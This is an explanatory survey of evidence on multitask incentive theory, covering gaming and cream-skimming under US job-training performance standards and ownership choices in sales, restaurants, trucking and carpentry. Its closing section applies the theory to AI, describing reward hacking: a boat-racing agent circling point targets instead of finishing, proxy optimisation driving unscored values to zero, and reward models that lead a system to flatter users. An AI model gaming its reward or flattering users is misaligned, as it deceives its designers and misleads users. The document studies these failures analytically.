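| 10 points more employed on leaving | −$12 | −$207 | +$254 | +$367 |
| $100 more in weekly earnings 13 weeks later | −$374 | −$1,205 | +$674 | −$2,076 |
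| 10 points more employed 13 weeks later | +$151 | −$187 | +$258 | +$1,872 |

None of the table's 16 estimates for gains in total earnings is statistically significant at the 5% level. Heckman and colleagues also ran 16 similar tests for gains in employment. Only one was significant, and it linked higher wages on leaving the program to smaller employment gains for women. In all 32 tests, no measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in gains between groups.

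Training can make the relationship between short-run results and long-run gains negative by encouraging people to study more. A trainee who goes on to community college counts as jobless after 13 weeks, though she may earn more for the rest of her life. This would also explain the result most favourable to short-run measures among the earlier studies that Heckman and colleagues review. In a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides, short-run employment and earnings did predict earnings gains. All the trainees were preparing for the same occupation, so few had reason to continue their education.

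These estimates are imprecise, and many are consistent with a modest relationship in either direction. They also compare different kinds of people, so they are good evidence about selection but weaker evidence about effort. They suggest that an agency would not help the programme by favouring groups with good results, but an agency that taught the same people better might still improve its results.

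John Burghardt and Peter Schochet compared training centres in the Job Corps, a federal programme for young people. Some centres had ranked in the top third nationally for three years in a row, and others in the bottom third. Using an experiment that measured the centres' effects on trainees over the next 48 months, they found no systematic relationship between a centre's ranking and its effect. A centre's rank could reflect its trainees more than its teaching, in which case an award for rank would not reward good teaching.

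Measuring results later didn't reliably improve predictions of participants' gains. In the JTPA data, results 13 weeks after participants left were usually worse predictors than results on the day they left. In the home health aide programme, results at three months predicted gains better than results on leaving, but waiting until six months added little.

### Enrolling people who would do well anyway

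Critics of the programme worried most about cream-skimming, which means choosing clients for their likely measured results rather than for how much they would gain. It is hard to detect because people also choose whether to apply. For example, most eligible adults with steady low-paid jobs never applied, so trainees had worse job prospects than eligible people in general, even if agencies preferred the applicants with the best prospects.

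Heckman and colleagues describe a study in which Kathryn Anderson and others compared trainees in Tennessee in 1987 with all eligible adults. Anderson and her coauthors estimated that the share of trainees placed in jobs would have fallen from 70.7% to 61.6% if eligible people had taken part at random. That difference includes any effect of who chose to apply.

James Heckman and Jeffrey Smith used data from four agencies to study each step between eligibility and enrolment separately. Many of the least educated people had never heard of the programme, and staff had little to do with that. But among applicants an agency had already accepted, those who were black, poorer, less educated or without recent work were less likely to enrol. Staff had the most influence at this step, although some of these applicants may have chosen to withdraw.

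In Corpus Christi, Texas, by contrast, Heckman, Smith and Christopher Taber found that caseworkers tended to accept the applicants with the lowest expected earnings, despite the awards. They attribute this to a preference for helping the most disadvantaged. The study covers only one agency, but it looks at the decision that caseworkers controlled most directly. The size of the average award may explain why this preference survived, since a caseworker who acted on it gave up a small chance of extra money for her agency and no money of her own.

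Cragg compared states and treated the incentive as stronger where an agency had to meet more standards before it earned anything. He combined these rules with a national survey that followed young people from the late 1970s, including 467 who enrolled in JTPA or the programme before it. The survey recorded their work experience, which the federal adjustments to the standards did not account for.

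Cragg compared people who had spent 10% of their time since school in work with others who had spent 60%. In states with low unemployment and no further adjustment of the standards, the less experienced person was 2.8 times as likely to enrol under weak incentives but only 2.3 times as likely under strong ones. Where agencies could appeal to the state about unexpected difficulties, the ratio rose from 2.9 under weak incentives to 3.3 under strong ones. He concluded that stronger incentives encouraged cream-skimming and that an appeals process could offset it.

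His other results are less clear. The share of a state's budget that went to awards had little explanatory power, although a larger share should have strengthened the incentive. He also found no change in the average amount of cream-skimming when JTPA replaced a programme that had no performance awards. The differences between states may therefore reflect something besides the awards, or the measures of incentives may have been too crude.

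Cragg also found that trainees' earnings grew more in states with stronger incentives, and he judged that this benefit outweighed the harm from selection. But he compared earnings before and after training. People often apply when their earnings have just fallen, so part of the growth would have happened without training. Agencies under pressure to show results may also prefer people who are likely to recover quickly. His 1997 article, *Performance Incentives in the Public Sector*, found that trainees with more work experience, whom strong incentives favoured, had smaller increases in earnings.

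### How much did selection cost?

Choosing people with good prospects wastes money only if other people would have gained more. Heckman and colleagues found little sign that they would have. Women in the middle and upper parts of the earnings range gained roughly the same amount over 18 months, while those in the bottom fifth gained nothing. This comparison assumes that training does not change how people rank by earnings. Excluding disadvantaged people could still be unfair, and the law directed agencies to serve those "most in need".

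Selecting applicants with good job prospects would have had different effects for women and men. Women on welfare gained about $3,600 over 30 months, while other women lost about $950, so an agency that avoided welfare recipients because few of them found work quickly would have passed over the women who gained more. Men who already had a job when they applied gained about $2,800 over 18 months, while men who were not looking for work lost about $2,200, so selecting men with good prospects would have raised the total gain.

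Most of the other differences between groups were not statistically significant, but many were large. Heckman and colleagues acknowledge that, for women, there could be substantial losses that their sample was too small to detect. It is safest to conclude only that they found no consistent efficiency loss from cream-skimming, not that it was harmless.

### Paying agencies to enrol harder cases

The Department of Labor tried to remove the incentive to cream-skim by lowering the standard for agencies that enrolled people with poor prospects. For each characteristic, it multiplied a weight by the percentage of trainees who had it and subtracted the result from a baseline. In 1992 and 1993 the baseline for employment was 86%, and the weight for high school dropouts was 0.184. An agency that trained only dropouts therefore had a standard 18.4 percentage points lower than that of an otherwise identical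 agency that trained none. In 1993 the adjusted employment standards ranged from about 37% to 74%.

The department recalculated the weights every two years from national data, so they changed for reasons no single agency controlled. Courty and colleagues used three of these changes to test whether agencies responded. Using records of 682,515 people who left the programme between 1993 and 1998, they compared changes in a group's weight with changes in its share of each agency's trainees.

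When a group's weight rose, its share rose, and the employment rate of its members fell by about 2 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the weight. The drop suggests that agencies had already been taking the most employable members of each group and had to take less employable ones to expand it. The weights could discourage agencies from avoiding dropouts in general, but agencies could still choose the dropouts with the best prospects.

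These results may also explain why other studies found so little cream-skimming. If the adjustments worked, agencies had less to gain from avoiding disadvantaged groups, so they might rarely have done so even if they cared about the awards.

The size of the agencies' response is less certain. Courty and colleagues calculate that raising the weight for women by one standard deviation would raise women's share of enrolment by 14.7 percentage points. But one standard deviation is 0.133, and the weight was never higher than 0.072. By the same calculation, the actual fall in the weight from 0.072 to 0.050 would lower women's share by only about 2.4 points. The weight for dropouts fell from 0.184 to 0.084 in 1994, but their share of trainees rose from 21% to 22%. Other weights changed at the same time, so this does not refute the main finding, but it suggests that large shifts were rare.

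The effect on enrolment was also no longer statistically significant when Courty and colleagues excluded welfare recipients. In the full sample, the weights in the earnings standard had no detectable effect on enrolment.

They also argue that selection within groups mattered much less than selection between them, because the standard deviation of employment rates between groups was 43 points, compared with the 2-point fall. But most of that variation was luck that agencies could not have predicted, so it is weak evidence of how much they could have gained by choosing between groups. Many groups at a given agency contained only a few people, so their employment rates were often 0% or 100%. With one person in each group, the standard deviation would have been about 47 points even if everyone had the same prospects.

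### Choosing when a trainee has finished

Agencies had some freedom over when they recorded that a trainee had left. Someone who was out of work in May might have a job by July, so staff could improve the measured result by waiting to record the departure.

The yearly standard gave agencies another reason to choose carefully when to record trainees' results. Suppose that the standard is 60% and that 100 trainees finish each year, of whom 55 have jobs. The agency misses the standard every year. If it records 10 of this year's jobless trainees in next year's figures, it reports 55 jobs among 90 people, or 61%, and earns the award without helping anyone else find work. Next year it reports 55 among 110, or 50%, but it would have missed the standard anyway. An agency with results well above the standard can do the reverse, recording jobless trainees early while still meeting the standard.

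If staff only change a reported date, the government gets nothing for its money, but trainees lose nothing. The harm is greater if staff spend time managing dates instead of helping people, or end someone's training early to improve the figures. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke tested which of these was happening and found that strategic reporting harmed the organisation's true goal.

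*The Performance of Performance Standards* (2011), a book edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues that shares its title with the 2002 paper, classifies agencies' responses to performance standards by their effect. Accounting manipulations leave the real work unchanged. Gaming raises the measure and harms the organisation. In a marginal misallocation, agencies do something useful when something else would have been more useful. Effort substitution in the multitask model can take this last form, since a teacher who concentrates on basic skills is still doing something useful.

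### Testing whether rewards spoil a measure

As with school test scores, a measure can become less informative once money depends on it. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *A General Test of Gaming*, test for this by comparing the correlation between the measure and the true goal before and after the measure starts to count for rewards. A fall in the correlation indicates gaming.

Suppose that an agency's measured result is its trainees' true gain plus luck, and that the two are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. The correlation between the result and the gain is then 1/√2, or 0.71. When awards begin, some agencies manipulate their results much more than others, which adds an unrelated term with a variance of 2. The correlation falls to 1/√4, or 0.5.

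In *A general test for distortions in performance measures* (2008), Courty and Marschke applied the test to public-sector data and found evidence consistent with gaming. The test is especially useful because agencies hide gaming, and it doesn't require anyone to observe the gaming. But it does require an estimate of the true goal, which few organisations have.

The test would miss gaming if every agency inflated its results by the same amount, because the correlation would stay at 0.71. The correlation can also fall without gaming. If the awards led the weakest agencies to catch up with the best, true gains would vary less between agencies. If their variance halved, the correlation would fall to 0.58, and the test would wrongly indicate gaming. A change in the economy could have a similar effect. *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, which applies the test to financial measures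 that companies use in pay, therefore tracks changes over time against a comparison group. It also accounts for firms choosing whether to use those measures.

### Short courses and quick placements

The multitask theory predicts that agencies will shift money and staff time towards services that produce jobs quickly, and away from longer training whose benefits arrive after the government has stopped measuring. The early standards directly encouraged this, because until 1987 one of the measures for adults was the cost per trainee who entered employment, so a long course counted against an agency even if it worked.

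The best evidence comes from Carolyn Heinrich's studies of the agency in Cook County, Illinois, which Heckman and colleagues summarise in the 2002 paper. The agency used performance-based contracts with the organisations that provided its training. When choosing between them, it gave most weight to how they had performed against earlier standards for cost per placement. It also set its contractors much higher targets than the state had set for the agency, as insurance against some of them failing, and this gave them a stronger incentive than the state had intended.

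This shows that low-cost placement guided the agency's decisions, but not what it would have bought without the awards. The effect of the awards is also hard to isolate because, as Heinrich finds in the 2011 book, decisions about whom to enrol and which services to give them often depended on each other. An agency that enrolled people who were almost ready for work would sensibly offer them job-search help instead of a long course. Its spending would look like effort substitution even if each client received the right service. The records therefore support the prediction about effort less firmly than they support the findings on selection and timing.

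### What later laws changed

The Workforce Investment Act (WIA), which Congress passed in 1998, had replaced JTPA by 2000. It offered much the same services to a somewhat broader population. Its measures still included whether people found work, and it added whether they were still employed six months later. Other measures covered qualifications, customer satisfaction and the change in earnings from before the programme to after it.

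The change in earnings has the same weakness as Cragg's comparison, even though it resembles a gain. An agency can do well on it by enrolling people who have just lost a good job and will soon find another. The change in earnings may still be a better measure than the number of jobs. One of the older studies that Heckman and colleagues reviewed found that changes in wages and weeks worked predicted gains much better than employment soon after the programme did, although no measure worked consistently.

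WIA also dropped the statistical weights, and officials negotiated each target instead. Several analysts warned that this would bring back cream-skimming. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the need to meet targets might be the main factor in who received services locally. According to the 2011 book, officials also expected continuous improvement, which gave agencies a reason to hold back at first so they could show progress later.

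Congress replaced WIA with the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014. Its performance measures include employment in the second and fourth quarters after people leave a programme, and median earnings in the second. The law also requires a statistical model that adjusts targets for local conditions and the people served, restoring the approach used under JTPA. The measures are still levels of employment and earnings, so they do not distinguish a good programme from one whose clients would have done well anyway.

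### Dutch contracts with full payment by results

The Netherlands made a much larger share of providers' income depend on results than the United States did. Koning and Heinrich (2013) describe a Dutch system in which private welfare providers carried all the financial risk as well as the risk of delivering the service. In the American programs, the average award was 7% of the budget, so agencies kept most of their income whatever happened to their clients.

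Suppose that a Dutch-style contract pays €4,000 for each client who finds a job and nothing otherwise. Help costs €1,500 per client. It gives one client a 60% chance of a job and another a 30% chance, and neither would find work without it. The provider can expect €2,400 from the first client and €1,200 from the second, so it helps only the first, even if a job for the second would be worth €10,000 to society. A caseworker in Corpus Christi could favour the neediest applicants at little cost to her agency, but a provider on this contract would lose €300 on average each time it helped someone like the second client. The government could correct this by paying more for harder clients, as the American weights were meant to do, but it would have to know which clients are harder to place, and the provider usually knows more about that.

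## Data on how firms arrange pay, jobs and ownership

Most of the evidence so far concerns how people respond to a pay scheme that someone else chose. Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper also predicts who will own the equipment, which private activities an employer will allow, and how she will divide tasks between jobs. To test these predictions, researchers have to study arrangements that firms chose for their own reasons.

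### Salespeople on and off the payroll

In the 1980s, American makers of electronic components sold through their own employees in some districts and through independent representatives in others. *Integration of the Sales Force* (Anderson and Schmittlein, 1984) found that firms were more likely to use employees when they found it hard to judge each salesperson's performance. Anderson's companion study, *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee*, found the same across 159 sales districts and 13 manufacturers. According to Holmström and Milgrom, this difficulty was the best predictor of whether a firm used employees. Individual sales were hard to measure where people sold in teams or where records were expensive to keep.

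Holmström and Milgrom offer two explanations. The first applies their theory of ownership to customers' goodwill instead of the frame-maker's saws. An independent representative keeps the goodwill he builds up, and, as with the saws, noisier measurement of current output strengthens the case for employing him. The second is their argument for banning private business, since a firm can more easily stop an employee than an independent representative from selling other manufacturers' products during working hours.

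Both explanations fit the same pattern. Data on how often firms used independent representatives but barred them from selling rival products would help separate the effect of the ban from that of the ownership of goodwill. Anderson also found that firms used employees more where work other than selling, such as promoting new products, was important, which fits the theory too. But the sales studies came out before the theory, so it can explain their findings but did not predict them.

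### The rival explanation from specific investments

Anderson and Schmittlein were testing a different theory, Oliver Williamson's transaction cost analysis, which emphasises specific investments. These are skills or equipment worth more in one business relationship than elsewhere. For example, a representative who spends a year learning one manufacturer's products can demand better terms, because a replacement would need another year. The manufacturer can also press her to accept worse terms, because her knowledge is worth little to anyone else. Making her an employee may reduce this haggling.

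Complicated products may need both long training and team selling, which makes the two theories hard to separate. Suppose a manufacturer sells complicated products in 50 districts and simple ones in another 50. If it employs salespeople wherever training takes a long time, the data will show a strong link between team selling and employing salespeople, even if the difficulty of measuring sales played no part in its decision.

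The 1984 and companion studies reduced this problem by measuring specific investments and controlling for them statistically. Many firms also used both arrangements, so differences between firms, such as size, are less likely to explain the results. But unmeasured influences could still affect them. For example, a representative who tolerates risk well may both prefer to be independent and choose districts where sales are easy to track.

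The results on specific investments are also less favourable to the multitask theory than the 1991 paper suggests. Holmström and Milgrom report that transaction cost variables such as specific training were not significant, apart from access to confidential information. But Anderson and Schmittlein report in their own summary that firms used employees more as specific investments increased and when performance was hard to evaluate. The companion study also found general support for the transaction cost model. The sales data therefore support the idea that measurement matters but don't rule out the transaction cost explanation.

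### Restaurants run by franchisees and by managers

When Holmström and Milgrom published their 1991 paper, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. The paper cites work by Alan Krueger and by James Brickley and Frederick Dark on how the people who ran each kind were paid. A franchisee paid the chain a royalty of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest. The manager of a company-owned restaurant typically received no explicit incentive pay based on sales or profit.

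Holmström and Milgrom describe the franchisee's share as a commission of at least 90%, but he also pays the restaurant's costs. If an extra $100 of sales costs him $60 in food and wages and $10 in royalties, he keeps $30 of the $40 profit before royalties, or 75%. This is still a large difference from a manager who gets none of that profit, especially since the restaurants are otherwise so similar.

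The theory explains the difference because a restaurant, like the frame-maker's saws, has a long-term value that goes to its owner. But chains also choose which restaurants to own. If they keep the ones that head office can easily supervise, the managers may not need a bonus because head office is already watching them.

Lafontaine and Slade (2013) surveyed research on franchising and found that the patterns in the data were more robust than their match with theory. Where the standard agency model disagreed with the data, they modified it to fit better. A model adjusted this way needs testing on other data.

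### Truck drivers and on-board computers

Trucking provides a better test because the technology for measuring drivers' work changed. *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) examines why some American truck drivers owned their trucks while others drove a company's. A driver may prefer to drive fast and then take a long break, but driving fast wears out the truck. If he owns the truck, he pays for the wear. But an owner can refuse a return load and drive away, whereas a company driver who quits far from base has to find his own way home. Companies that rely on owner-drivers therefore have less control over their schedules.

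In the late 1980s, companies began to install on-board computers in trucks to record speed, acceleration and engine use. The simplest kind, a trip recorder, cost about $500. Once a company could see how its drivers treated its trucks, it had less reason to have them own the trucks.

In the sales studies, firms that could measure performance easily were more likely to use independent representatives, but in trucking better measurement should lead companies to use their own drivers. This is because accurate sales figures make it cheaper to pay a strong commission to someone who owns his business, while accurate driving records let a company protect its trucks without selling them to the drivers.

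Baker and Hubbard used government surveys of 19,308 tractor-trailers in 1987, when almost none had on-board computers, and 35,204 in 1992.

| Usual distance from base | Driver-owned, 1987 | Driver-owned, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50 to 200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% |
| All trucks | 14.6% | 10.1% |

They grouped trucks by state, cargo, trailer type and distance, and tested whether driver ownership fell most in the groups that adopted the most computers. Like the Quebec study of doctors, this compares each group with its own past. In the 426 groups that had both driver-owned and company-owned trucks in both years, a rise in computer use from 0% to 20% was associated with an 8% fall in the share of driver-owned trucks, and a 15% fall on long hauls. By this estimate, computers explain slightly more than a quarter of the overall decline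 in driver ownership.

A company might install computers because it had already decided to use more of its own drivers. To allow for this, Baker and Hubbard used the type of cargo to predict which groups would adopt computers. Insurers and some customers want records of how a truck was driven, and the value of those records depends on the cargo. If cargo affected changes in ownership only through computers, this method isolates the computers' effect, and it suggests that they explain about half of the decline in driver ownership. The assumption could fail if, for example, companies carrying chemicals had another reason during those years to stop using drivers who owned their trucks.

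The evidence has other weaknesses. Driver ownership nearly halved on the shortest hauls, although only about 7% of company drivers' trucks on those routes had computers, so something else was also reducing it. When Baker and Hubbard measured the change in the share of driver-owned trucks in percentage points across all 3,676 groups, the effect of computers was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They argue that this method understates the effect because nearly half of the groups had no driver-owned trucks in either year, so the share in those groups could not fall.

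They also checked whether computers changed how people drove. On long hauls, company trucks with trip recorders travelled 0.29 miles further per gallon than company trucks without computers. The gain for driver-owned trucks was 0.13 miles. Better maintenance could explain a gain for both, but the larger gain for company trucks suggests their drivers also drove more carefully. The difference between the gains is significant only at the 10% level. Without computers, company drivers on long hauls got about the same mileage as owners, which is surprising if ownership makes people drive better. This may be because companies installed computers where driving was worst, so the drivers they left unmonitored were already careful.

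The trucking data count against a simple version of the specific-investment theory, which predicts more company ownership of specialised equipment. In 1987, drivers owned about 18% of trucks that pulled specialised trailers, such as those for logs or livestock, compared with 14% of other trucks. Baker and Hubbard's explanation is that such trailers rarely carry return loads, so there is less to haggle over. They acknowledge that a more careful version of the theory might survive, because a trailer can be specialised for one kind of cargo and still be useful to many customers.

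Drivers' pay fits the 1991 paper less well than truck ownership does. The paper predicts that employees will receive a fixed wage, or at least a weaker commission than owners. But Baker and Hubbard note that companies generally pay both owner-operators and company drivers on intercity hauls by the mile or with a share of revenue. Company drivers therefore have incentive pay too, although owner-operators may receive a higher rate.

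### Drivers who also unload

Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, studied whether firms with goods to ship used their own trucks or hired an outside carrier. Their explanation depends on whether the driver's job includes unloading and sorting the cargo, which is valuable for packaged goods but unnecessary for gravel. A driver who has these duties can unload slowly and then speed to the next stop.

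Unloading also makes it harder to plan the truck's next trip. Dispatchers, who assign trucks to loads, said in interviews that they could predict how long a simple delivery would take to within half an hour, but that the time for a delivery with a lot of unloading could vary by two or three hours. This is a bigger problem for an outside carrier, which depends on finding a good load for the return trip. Firms that want drivers to do more than drive therefore have a reason to own the trucks.

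Trip recorders show how long a driver spent at each stop, which makes a job with two duties easier to manage. More advanced computers also report the truck's location in real time, which helps a carrier find the truck's next load. Baker and Hubbard therefore predicted that trip recorders would move work to firms' own fleets and that the extra features of advanced computers would move it to outside carriers.

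They tested this with data from 1987, 1992 and 1997 on 2,773 groups of trucks. In groups where the use of trip recorders rose by 20 percentage points more, the share of trucks in firms' own fleets rose by about 2 points more. Replacing trip recorders with advanced computers in 20% of trucks went with a 3-point increase in outside carriers' share. A general tendency for growing fleets to buy more technology would not explain these opposite effects.

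The results are less consistent when split by period. Between 1987 and 1992, neither effect was statistically significant overall, and on short hauls, computers were associated with a shift to outside carriers, the opposite of the prediction. The surveys also did not record what drivers did besides driving, so the data show that ownership changed, but the role of job design is inferred from the model.

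### Who owns a carpenter's tools

Simester and Wernerfelt (2005), in *Determinants of Asset Ownership*, studied how employers and employees in the carpentry trade divide the ownership of tools. They found a trade-off between the employee's incentive to use a tool carefully and the employer's incentive to assign suitable work for it. A carpenter who owns his drill has a reason not to leave it on a building site, while an employer who owns it has a reason not to order work that would ruin it. Ownership depended partly on whether a tool was easily lost or stolen.

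This comparison is close to the example of the frame-maker's saws, because the carpenter is an employee whoever owns the tools. Comparing workers within one trade also removes many differences between industries. Specific investments probably don't explain who owns an ordinary hammer or drill, because it is just as useful on another employer's site. But employers and carpenters choose who owns the tools, and a careful carpenter may be more willing to buy his own.

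### Side businesses, outside work and the grouping of tasks

The operator of a petrol station that also repairs cars or sells groceries has several tasks. Slade (1996), in *Multitask Agency and Contract Choice*, used contracts between oil companies and service stations in Vancouver to test how a side business affects the incentive to sell petrol. Her model predicts weaker incentives for petrol sales when the side business is highly complementary to them. If drivers who stop for petrol also buy snacks, an operator who keeps the shop's profit already has a reason to attract them, so the oil company can pay him less for each litre.

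She measured complementarity by how much the price of one product affects demand for the other, and by whether luck affects both businesses in the same way. Shared luck makes it riskier to base the operator's income on both. These measures connect the test closely to the theory, but oil companies may choose the side business and the contract together. A busy roadside site, for example, might suit both a large shop and an operator on a salary.

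Slade's question concerns a side business that can help the principal, whereas the 1991 prediction about outside work concerns activities that benefit only the employee. Holmström and Milgrom suggest testing that prediction by comparing employees' freedom directly with their commission rates, since noise and risk aversion affect freedom in their model only through the commission rate. This would not work if the more highly paid salespeople also had more valuable private opportunities. None of the studies here compares freedom with commission rates, and the paper's own evidence for the prediction that people who work from home rely more on performance pay is casual observation.

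Of the three sets of predictions, those about ownership have the most support, because the evidence from salespeople, restaurants, trucks and tools broadly agrees, and the trucking studies follow changes over time. The evidence for a link between ownership and the strength of incentive pay is weaker, since the link fits the data on restaurants better than the data on truck drivers.

These studies have hardly tested the prediction that firms should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A good test would need data on the tasks in each job, how accurately the firm measures each task, and the incentive pay attached to it. Researchers could then see whether a task moves to a different job when a new technology makes it easier to measure. Such a test would be especially useful because the opposite grouping can be better in Corts's model, where one measure covers several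 tasks.

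## Formal models that carry the argument to machine learning

Economists built the multitask theory for people who work for pay, but some computer scientists now apply it to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a system tries actions, a reward function scores each one, and training adjusts the system so that it scores higher. The reward function is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. When a system does well on the proxy but badly on the true objective, researchers call this reward hacking.

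| Employment | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Principal | Designer |
| Agent | Trained system |
| Pay formula | Reward function |
| Tasks that nobody measures | Qualities that the reward function leaves out |
| Limited working time | Limited computation, or limited resources in the world |
| Baseline effort on a fixed wage | What the system does before this reward shapes it |

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

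Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an incomplete contract, one that leaves out some of the situations that matter. Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting is costly and courts can't verify some facts. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, but instead of facts that courts can't verify, they omit goals that nobody knows how to turn into a score a system can learn from. They conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. For example, a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

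They also apply the 1991 model directly. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward it for helping traffic flow by accommodating other drivers. She may do better to reward quick arrival less than she could, or to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether. The same reasoning supports weaker incentive pay for teaching basic skills.

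Their equivalent of selling the business to the agent is to give the system the true objective as its reward, but the designer can't write that objective down. They suggest a partial step, such as also rewarding a system that tags photographs on a social network for the network's size, its advertising revenue or a lack of bad publicity. In the terms of the earlier model, these measures are less distorted than a count of correct tags but much noisier, because one tagging system has little influence on any of them.

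"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" focuses on the norms and penalties that surround a contract. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even if her contract mentions only boxes, because she expects that if she broke it she would have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. Experiments with human workers may therefore understate how far a trained system would neglect an unscored quality. A language model might be an exception, since it learns a good deal about human norms from text before it is trained on any reward.

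### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that changes the world step by step to increase a proxy. People care about L attributes of the world, but the proxy covers only J of them, and a resource constraint prevents the robot from increasing all L at once.

In their example, a company cares about four attributes of a content recommendation system: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below zero.

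| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point on the way | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every unscored attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Similarly, the home contractor stopped taking any care once he earned a bonus for punctuality.

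How much harm this does depends on two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute's value relative to the resources it uses falls as its amount increases. Second, some unscored attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. If both conditions hold, optimising the proxy for long enough makes people arbitrarily badly off. In the example, the damage is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. If all four attributes had the same constant value and used the same constant amount of resources, moving resources between them would do no harm. Like the result for the home contractor, the theorem is strongest when the neglected part is essential.

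One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the robot leave unscored attributes as they are, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard because the designer has to protect attributes she may not have thought of.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy as the world changes. At the start of the example, an extra unit of revenue uses up a seventh as much of the constraint as an extra unit of diversity, so a proxy made of revenue and engagement quality is the right one. Once all four attributes reach 5, the company should switch the system off. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources. Otherwise, the best result the company can guarantee comes from switching it off at once. The company must also be able to see all four attributes, including those it can't score. The bonus contracts in the Munich experiment depended on the same condition.

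### Scores that reward studying or cheating

An unscored activity can still attract effort, because it may raise several scores at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model a student who divides a fixed amount of effort between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework answers. The teacher sees only the test and homework scores.

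Suppose a unit of effort spent cheating adds 3 points to the test score, a unit spent copying adds 3 points to the homework score, and a unit spent studying adds 2 points to each score. Cheating is then the quickest way to raise the test score, and copying is the quickest way to raise the homework score. But if the test and the homework count equally, a unit of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, while a unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying is the best choice as long as the test counts for between one-third and two-thirds of the grade.

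If studying added only 1 point to each score, no weights would work. The student could replace 3 units of studying with 1 unit of cheating and 1 of copying, get the same scores and have a unit of effort left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if a student can't match the scores from the desired mix of activities by spending less effort on a different mix, some set of weights makes the desired mix his best choice. They also prove that a straight-line formula works whenever any rule that never lowers a grade for a higher score would work. This condition excludes deductions such as the earlier one for coaching.

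Some researchers don't consider secrecy a robust defence against gaming, because people can learn about a rule from the decisions it produces, and insiders learn more than outsiders. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead assumes that the people being judged may not fully understand the rule or how their actions affect what it measures. In its model, they only need to pass with a reasonably high probability, so they have no reason to keep raising their scores.

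Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, apply the same framework to language models. The prompt acts as the scoring rule, and the computation that the designer allows is the effort budget. One copy of a model cannot produce some mixes of qualities, because the prompt can refer only to broad features of the output. A designer who wants a reading list on several topics may do better to ask different copies for different topics and merge the lists. This resembles giving each task to a different worker, except that a second copy adds only computing costs, without the additional risk premium that a second worker may require.

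### A distortion index for AI systems

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the most direct use of Holmström and Milgrom's model. They assume that a task has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to the evaluation, and that it has limited resources to divide among the qualities. They later add a fifth assumption about systems that use tools.

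The designer values quality i at wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards it at rᵢ. The system behaves as if it gave each quality an effective weight:

scored quality: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

unscored quality: (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here the alignment gap, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's objective, which the system has partly absorbed. Wang and Huang prove that unscored qualities never get more effort than the designer would want, and that the total value is always lower than it could be. The proof is sound within the model, and they acknowledge that the basic idea comes from the 1991 paper.

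They add a distortion index, the effective weight divided by the true weight wᵢ. A designer can often calculate how a reward model, the program that produces the score, responds to each quality, so she could estimate the index before releasing the system. Few employers can do this for a pay scheme. For example, if human raters find it hard to tell a pleasant wrong answer from an unwelcome correct one, the reward model may overvalue pleasing the user. The index for that quality would then be high, and the designer could expect the system to flatter users.

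Wang and Huang's Corollary 1(c) states that a scored quality gets too little effort when its index is below 1. A counterexample shows this is wrong. Suppose two qualities are each worth 1, the evaluation scores only the first, at half its value, and λ is 0.5. The effective weights are 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 for the scored quality and 0.5 for the other. The designer wants equal effort on both, but if quality rises with the square root of effort, the system puts 69% of its effort into the scored one, which is too much even though its index is 0.75.

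The error comes from comparing the index with 1. The system divides a fixed budget, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter, and halving them all would not change how it divides that budget. In this example, the dividing line between too little and too much effort is about 0.64. The claim that an index above 1 means too much effort can also fail, when another quality has a much higher index. The index can still rank qualities that are equally important and equally easy to improve.

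### Do more tools make the problem worse?

Wang and Huang also argue that reward hacking grows without limit as a system gains tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a fifth of all pairs interact, 10 tools add at least 19 qualities and 100 tools add at least 1,090. A developer who adds one check per tool would cover at most 53% of the qualities with 10 tools and 9% with 100.

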